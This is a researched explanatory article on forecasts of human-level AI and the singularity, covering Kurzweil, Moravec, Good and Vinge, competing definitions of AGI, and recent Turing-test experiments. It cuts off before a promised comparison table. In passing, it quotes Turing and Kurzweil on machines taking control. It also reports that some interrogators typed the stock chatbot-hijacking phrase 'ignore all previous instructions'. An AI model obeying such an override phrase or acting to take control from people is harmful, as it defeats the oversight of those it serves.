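# Milestone-based forecasts of human-level AI and the technological singularity

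## What do these forecasts claim, and where did they come from?

In a milestone-based forecast of human-level AI, the forecaster picks an event, such as a machine passing a particular test, and predicts the year it will happen. Human-level AI broadly means artificial intelligence that matches people at intellectual work in general. Many authors call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some forecasters also predict a technological singularity, a period of change too fast or too deep for people today to foresee. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who has worked on AI for more than sixty years. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045.

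### The three steps

In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil uses the Turing test as his milestone and predicts that a computer will pass it by 2029. In the test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. To get the year, he plots the amount of computing that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, estimates how much computing a human mind needs, and extends the trend until it reaches that amount. He expects people to reach the singularity later by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, so that a single train of thought can draw on both.

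In that interview he gave 2029 as the year for the Turing test "and also AGI", by which he meant a computer that can do basically anything a human can. Passing the test that year would not show that the AGI forecast was right, because a machine might converse well enough to fool the judges and still fall short of people at most other intellectual work.

Some of these steps could also happen without the others. Computing could go on getting cheaper at the old rate without anyone finding the software that turns it into intelligence, which would delay the milestone. Engineers could instead reach human-level AI through better methods on very expensive hardware, in which case Kurzweil's date would be roughly right but his reasoning would be wrong. Or human-level AI could arrive and leave human brains as they are, because nobody can build a good enough link or because few people want one. The strongest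 dependence is that of the merger on the milestone, since connecting a brain to mediocre software would add little beyond faster access to what a phone already offers. Kurzweil's 2045 claim therefore depends on his 2029 claim, which does not require the merger.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

The trend step relies on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil contrasts the series 1, 2, 3, 4, which he says economists assume, with 1, 2, 4, 8. Ten steps after the initial 1, the linear series reaches 11 and the doubling series reaches 1,024.

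A forecaster might expect human-level AI to become practical once a dollar buys a thousand times as much computing as it does today. That gain takes almost exactly ten doublings, so the date is twenty years away if each doubling takes two years, or ten years away if each takes one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) thought that a thousandfold gain had once taken twenty years but took only ten by the late 1990s.

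A forecaster who underestimates the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand is off by only ten doublings, which is a decade or two. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, since a pace half as fast as expected doubles the whole wait. If something other than hardware is holding AI back, this calculation can't predict when human-level AI will arrive.

The method also requires choosing a price at which human-level computing must be available. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had estimated it would take about a trillion calculations per second to match a human being, and that the latest hardware gave 135 billion per second for each dollar. By those figures, enough computing to match a human cost less than eight dollars in 2024, five years before the date he drew from the curve. He was speaking loosely on the radio and presumably had some further condition in mind. Moravec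 was more explicit. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he tried to estimate when that would happen.

### Where the pieces came from

The milestone goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. His 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversational test, and gave a rough date for success around the end of the century. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview, Kurzweil complained that Turing wrote only a few lines about the test and didn't make clear how to run it. In a 1951 text quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

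The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for that expectation. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument for the explosion used no cost curve, and he thought the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

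Moravec based his forecasts on when computers would match the brain's processing power. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his account of how his views changed, starts in the early 1970s, when he was struggling to make a mainframe process images from a pair of cameras and concluded that AI researchers were short of computing power by a huge factor. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec put the brain at about a trillion operations per second. In 1974 he figured that an Apollo-scale effort could wire together enough chips to match it in about ten years. By the end of the decade, with no such effort in sight, he was thinking instead of a supercomputer in about twenty years.

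In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the computing requirement to ten trillion operations per second and, as he later recalled, predicted that a machine of that power would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. According to the Social Science Research Council, he also believed that machines would match humans in perceiving and acting on the world, as well as in reasoning, within forty years. That meant by 2028, a year before Kurzweil's date. In 1998 he raised the requirement again, to a hundred trillion operations per second, and lowered the price to $1,000. His date was still in the 2020s or around 2030, because he had found that the cost of computing was falling faster than before.

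Part of this forecast has already been tested. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than the ten trillion operations per second given in *Mind Children*, but none of them ran anything like a human mind. Moravec had pointed out in 1998 that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for less. That is a reasonable explanation, but McCarthy's view could also be right. Researchers in those years lacked both the machines and the ideas, and we can't tell from this episode which shortage mattered more.

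The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, brought the hardware trend and Good's explosion together under the name that stuck. He described four routes to intelligence greater than human:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman;
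- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady progress of hardware. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," he wrote, so his window stays open until the end of 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. The economist John Quiggin (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Singularity has been postponed*, where he reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil under the line that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

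Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than commonly believed, in which case the hardware of 1993 could be ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. If so, he thought, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, performance curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s, and no runaway would ever start.

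Kurzweil's merger is close to Vinge's route through interfaces, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. Vinge thought this approach was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had hoped to find it safer too, but ended up unsure.

Kurzweil arranged these ideas in a sequence and attached a year to each. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave 2029 as the year for human-level AI. He recalls that a Stanford conference called in response produced an average estimate of a hundred years. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated 2029, added 2045 for the singularity and popularized the word. He expects computers to be connected in the 2030s to the neocortex, the part of the brain where, as he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, "we do our thinking", with nanotechnology playing a large part. *The Singularity Is Nearer*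 (2024) updated the argument and kept both years.

### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge credits the term to von Neumann, although it is unclear from Ulam's sentence which of the two men used it. Good wrote of an intelligence explosion instead, but later authors often treat that event as the singularity.

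| Source | The event | Does it require intelligence beyond the human? | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, on a conversation with von Neumann | Technology and ways of life change faster and faster until human affairs cannot continue in their familiar form | Not mentioned | None |
| Good | Machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind | Yes, in machines | Probably before the end of the twentieth century |
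| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence appears and takes over the driving of progress | Yes, in machines, networks or enhanced people | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | People merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence | Yes, in people joined to machines | 2045 |

These are different events, and one could happen without the others. Discoveries in medicine and energy, all made by people of ordinary intelligence, could transform human life enough to fit Ulam's description. Vinge considered that possibility but didn't count it as the Singularity. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. Good's intelligence explosion could happen without any human brain being connected to a computer. Vinge would call that a singularity, but Kurzweil's 2045 claim would be false. People might also link themselves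 to computers that improve at a steady pace, without machines designing ever better machines. That would fulfill Kurzweil's forecast but not Good's. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are therefore dates for different events and shouldn't be read as a fifteen-year disagreement about one.

Kurzweil uses the term inconsistently. In 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the singularity is where computers "change who we are", a description some people would already apply to the smartphone. He described it to BBC Science Focus as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is hard to reconcile with a future in which people and AI have become the same thing. Others use the word even more loosely. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a claim too vague to score as a forecast when he said, at an event reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), that in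 ten years people will realise that the present day was "the foothills of the singularity".

### Kurzweil's dates in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil has kept to both years. In his description of an October 2025 lecture, quoted in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*, he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and "then quickly soar past us". At the lecture, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will expand a millionfold, which he called the singularity. He had given much the same dates in a podcast interview earlier that year, according to TWiT's recap, *Beyond AGI*. In that interview he defined AGI more strictly, as expertise in every field at once, and said the merger would not require surgery.

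In January 2026, Kurzweil told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029," as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. Elon Musk was predicting 2026, and Kurzweil replied that systems that year would resemble AGI but not convince people. "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it," he said. Here the sign of success has changed from a test to general agreement, which is much harder to pin to a year.

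Kurzweil was less consistent about the singularity. TeamDay reports that he still holds to 2045, yet quotes him as saying that the next ten years will reach "my definition of singularity", in which everyone is at least a thousand times more intelligent. That points to about 2036. Both dates could fit the same growth curve. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money, which would make it about a thousand times faster in ten years and a million times faster in twenty. If intelligence grew in step with computing, which is a large assumption, it would increase about a thousandfold by 2036 and a millionfold by 2046. But steady doubling has no point at which the curve breaks or becomes infinite, so the year of the singularity on this definition depends on which multiple Kurzweil chooses.

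## What would count as human-level AI?

Forecasters who agree on every fact about AI can still give different dates for human-level AI because they use different milestones. Some look for a machine that people mistake for a person in conversation. Others require it to complete a list of tasks, or measure a range of mental abilities one at a time. Survey researchers usually ask about jobs and tasks instead.

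### Imitating a person

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He thought that the original question, whether machines can think, was too meaningless to discuss.

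Turing believed that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. That capacity is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he used as his example. The machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they simply guessed. This is easier than matching people in general, which Turing didn't claim such a machine would do.

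Turing also saw that a machine might think well but fail because it thought so differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that the objection wouldn't matter if a machine passed anyway. A machine can also fail by being too good. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to an addition problem comes after a thirty-second pause and is wrong. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that Turing meant the test as a thought experiment, since he kept varying the conditions and never specified a controlled trial. Anyone forecasting when a machine will pass has to supply the missing rules.

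In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each trial has one computer, three human foils and three judges. The foils must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews all four participants by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The participants may invent their life stories. Humans who use machine intelligence don't qualify as foils.

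The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four participants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

A computer can meet the first condition and fail the second, as in this invented trial:

| | Verdict on the computer | Computer's rank | Foil 1 | Foil 2 | Foil 3 |
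|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Human | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge B | Human | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Judge C | Machine | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Median rank | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The computer fooled Judges A and B, but it fails because its median rank ties with Foil 1's and falls below the other two. The ranking condition excludes a machine that is believable but a little less convincing than most people. It is also sensitive to luck. If Judge A had swapped the ranks of the computer and Foil 2, both would have had a median of 2 and the computer would have passed. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail this condition fairly often, because judges ranking at random will often put two foils above it.

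A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A three-member committee must settle such details. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose the third.

Compared with Turing's prediction, the bet gives each judge 24 times as long with the machine and requires the machine to do about as well as real people. Both are Turing tests, but a forecast for one could easily be decades off for the other.

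### Lists of tasks

Conversation leaves out much of what people do, so some forecasts require several different achievements. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions of this kind. One is about "weakly general" AI, and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out its criteria. The other is about "general" AI, and its full criteria appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

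| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions and try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require knowledge about the world | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
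| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Follow written instructions to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

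Both questions require a single system to do everything on the list. For "general" AI, the system must be unified enough to explain its answers or report its progress as it builds the car. Neither question requires a demonstration, because a confident and credible statement from the developers is enough to settle it, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

A list of milestones is complete only when a machine has met all of them, and the last one met may not be the most important. In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four "weakly general" criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game, first released in 1984. His count draws on three different models, while the question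 requires a single system. This gap is probably small, because newer models can generally do what older ones did.

The order surprised at least one forecaster. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had expected the Turing test to be the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an adversary. AI companies have had strong commercial reasons to improve conversation and mathematics, but few customers want a model that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date for "weakly general" AI may now depend mainly on when someone tries to meet the criteria.

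A list of tasks can also be too easy to satisfy, because developers could train one model on exactly these tasks without making it good at others. Someone on Manifold reasonably worried about this even for the harder question and opened a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The price implied a 76% chance that the system that settles the question won't deserve to be called AGI, but the market was tiny, so the figure means little.

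### Profiles of ability

Another approach grades machines on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed rating systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme covers mental tasks, and ratings depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

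AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso but narrow system because it plays only the board game Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the general systems of about 2024 reached only "emerging AGI". The next level, "competent AGI", is the closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. It requires a system to match the median skilled adult across most tasks, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and proposes a framework of cognitive abilities to make measurement more rigorous.

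*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It takes its tasks from psychology and divides mental abilities according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many different tests vary together. The framework has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Each ability's points are divided among its parts. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. GPT-4 got both points for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus.

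| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

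GPT-5 scored zero on storing new information from experience. A person can recall next week what a colleague explained today, but GPT-5 could not. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long texts to work from, and hide unreliable recall by adding web search. These workarounds can make a system look more general than it is. They can also be all a user needs, which is one reason a system might be very useful long before it scores 100.

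The total depends on choices that others could make differently. Weighting the ten areas equally is a convention, and full marks would require a mastery of all ten that many graduates lack. The test's designers warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and objects that averaging assumes strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten results together would have given GPT-5 a total of zero.

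These scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models on their website, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The 57 usefully illustrates the method but is a poor guide to current systems.

### How Kurzweil's definition changed

In the 2002 bet, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 judges would be unable to reliably tell a machine from ordinary people. By 2024 he was giving the same year for a computer that can do basically anything a human can, and in 2025 for one with expertise in every field.

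No human being meets that last standard. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid it because they want to compare machines with one well-educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all such people. The standard also conflicts with the bet, in which a computer that displayed expert knowledge of law, surgery and Sanskrit would reveal that it wasn't human. A machine could pass the bet's test with the knowledge of an average adult, or have every kind of expertise and be very bad at imitating a human.

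Kurzweil has kept the year but made the event harder, so he hasn't lowered the standard to save his forecast. But a pass in the bet would not show that he was right by his later definition. Nor would general acceptance that AGI has arrived, which he predicted in January 2026, because people who accept this may mean different things by AGI.

### Has it already arrived?

By some definitions, human-level AI already exists. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models have general intelligence. They used a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People judge one another's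 intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining how anyone's brain works, and they think machines should be judged the same way. They argue that, by that standard, current models have given stronger evidence of intelligence than we ask of individual people.

They rejected the claim that intelligence requires a body, arguing that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. They conceded that language models don't set their own goals, but argued that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. In response to the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they argued that one chess master might take ten years to reach a level that another reaches in one.

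Some philosophers were unconvinced. Commenting at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss bodily skills as an "anthropocentric bias". An alien on the radio might be intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He argued that a large enough table of stored answers could produce the right replies with no intelligence, so it matters how a system arrives at its output. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply published in *Nature*, makes a similar point. Engineers know how language models work, and in Vannacci's view that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to understanding.

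Vannacci wants evidence that a machine's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. No machine that its makers fully understood could provide that evidence, and if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would seem to fail this standard too. Maudlin and Vannacci are mostly disputing whether these systems have real intelligence. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will be able to do certain things can leave that question open. Story's objection matters more for predicting dates because it concerns which abilities belong on the list.

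Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability profile and AI researcher François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of these verdicts may be out of date.

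### Do people move the goalposts?

Many people in AI complain that the definition of intelligence changes each time a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a version of this complaint to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that once machines acquire an ability thought uniquely human, people dismiss it as mechanical. Chess was seen as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025 and received little news coverage.

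The usual reply is that the early tests were poor proxies. Deep Blue played chess well but could not hold a conversation or plan a journey. It was natural to expect that a machine that played well could do both, because people who play well can. On this view, researchers who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned from Deep Blue's victory.

One way to judge between these accounts is to check when the critics objected, since anyone who rejected a test before a machine passed it can't have been reacting to the pass. Critics of the Turing test have a decent record. The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues were arguing for something broader in 2016, well before GPT-4.5, and Turing himself acknowledged one serious weakness in 1950. The charge that critics were reacting to a pass looks stronger for chess, which lost its standing as a test only after a machine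 had won. But until someone built a machine that could play at champion level, nobody could have been sure how little else it would need to be able to do.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agreed with Huang's conclusion and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, but here he cited ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester thought several of them were closer to requirements for superintelligence.

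Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025, before the model existed, so it could not have tailored them to the model. However, the criteria are not very demanding. The first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Most people would not call a system that limited a human-level intelligence.

Money can also depend on how human-level AI is defined. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps certain special rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a claim that an expert panel must now verify. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", so the panel has to decide how much work counts as "most".

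### Giving up the human yardstick

Some researchers would rather stop comparing machines with people. In *The next Turing tests* (*Science*, August 2026), Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues argued that the Turing test still shapes how people think about AGI and superintelligence, although researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, the Cambridge research centre where one of the authors teaches, describes their alternative. Evaluators would ask whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or leaves them dependent, and how it affects society more widely.

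This approach avoids an oddity of all the definitions above, which count a machine as incomplete if it lacks a human ability that nobody needs from it. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, has little use for a score that includes musical judgment. But the approach does not help predict when machines will match people in general. It treats progress as many profiles suited to different purposes, so there is no single event for a forecaster to date.

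## Have machines passed Turing-style tests, and what does a pass show?

Several language models have passed short Turing-style tests in which people typed messages to a machine and a stranger at the same time. In the best-known experiments, people picked the machine as the human at least as often as they picked the stranger. The test in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet is much longer, and as of December 2026 there is no public record of anyone holding it.

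### The San Diego experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used Turing's original arrangement, in which an interrogator types to two hidden "witnesses", one human and one machine, and then decides which is the human. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen. An interrogator who guesses will pick the machine half the time, so a machine that is judged to be the human in 50% of its games is indistinguishable from a person by this measure. Some earlier experiments had only one witness per game, which is probably easier for the machine because an interrogator with nobody to compare it with may accept it as a slightly odd human.

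The two researchers released their first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the final version of May 2026 added a longer experiment. For the first experiment, they recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. Participants took turns as interrogator and human witness in 1,023 games of up to five minutes. The median game had eight messages.

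Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B under two sets of instructions each. The basic instructions said that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and included recent news and some details of the game. The fuller instructions added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

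| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA as a check that interrogators were trying. Random guessing would have given every system a score of about 50%, but interrogators chose the real person over ELIZA in more than three quarters of games. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than actual people. Jones and Bergen think this is because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and chatbots behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real student does. The human witnesses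 also had no persona to follow, and might have matched the machine if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, a standard trick for hijacking chatbots. Few people tried either, and those who did may just have been better judges. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst.

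Because five minutes split between two conversations gives judges little time, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each with new Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the persona. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. The fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% is hard to interpret because the model changed along with the time limit. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, which won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones among Prolific workers, but with only about 145 games in each group, that drop could be due to chance. If it is real, extra time helps judges somewhat, and two hours might help them much more.

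### Why other experiments gave different results

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got nearly the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put the interrogator and the human contestant in separate rooms and set no time limit. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37 games. To set a standard for the machine, the researchers followed Turing and also ran the parlour game he started from, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The men fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games.

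They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to judge the computer, far longer than the five minutes most San Diego participants had. But even in their own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and Jones and Bergen's models also passed in fifteen-minute games.

The model and its instructions seem a more likely cause. GPT-4-Turbo came out in 2023, and the researchers told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Interrogators in San Diego also identified GPT-4o, a model from the same family, as a machine within five minutes in 79% of games when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other models because progress has become incremental.

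A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), makes that doubtful. It also set no time limit but used the newer ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers expected the model to fail because models learn from relatively little Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In their final verdicts on 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times, and undecided three times.

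A common complaint about the San Diego result is that the people who wrote the persona deserve some of the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen replied that every program needs instructions, and that a model with none would admit to being an AI. Human witnesses, however, don't need a page of advice on how to seem human. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen addressed the complaint by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to write its own instructions. It created the role of a young Finn who types quickly, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question.

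Judges in this test often treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. In the 23 rounds where they gave it as a reason, they were right twice and wrong fifteen times. Their assumption that chatbots find colloquial Finnish difficult was reasonable but out of date.

The Finnish pass is weaker evidence than it first appears. With only 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about one third to two thirds. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each while also having to answer another judge's questions. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed a possible clue.

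How much the judge can ask also matters. *Turing-like tests for language and vision* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 tests, far more than any other study here. In most of them, a judge looked at a recorded answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. The answers included picture captions, word associations, conversations and responses to three visual tasks. According to the study's 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges of the conversations recognised people as people 66% of the time and machines as machines 47% of the time. The average is about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

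The same researchers then let judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, and the judges were right every time. Unlike a judge reading a transcript, a live interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer or ask about something a commercial chatbot will refuse to discuss. When the researchers used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, judges made some mistakes, but they did better as the number of exchanges grew. These models were old by the time the study was published, so it is better evidence of how the test's design affects results than of what machines could do in late 2026.

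Speech was harder for machines than text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine voice systems and asked 397 listeners to judge the recordings, most of which lasted under a minute. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. None of the systems passed, even though nobody was interrogating them. The systems were close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely said "um", all faults that a typed test hides.

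Li and colleagues stopped collecting judgments in September 2025, and their result may no longer hold. In October 2026, the company Tavus announced that 26 of 54 people had mistaken its new video system for a real person in a one-minute call, compared with 2.4% for its previous system (Zhang Mengran, *First to Pass the "Video Turing Test"*, 2026). The improvement is large, though one minute gives people little chance to test the system.

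### How close is this to the bet?

All of these tests are easier in some way than the one Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on in 2002. The table compares the bet with the three experiments in which people questioned modern chatbots by text and had to choose between a machine and a person.

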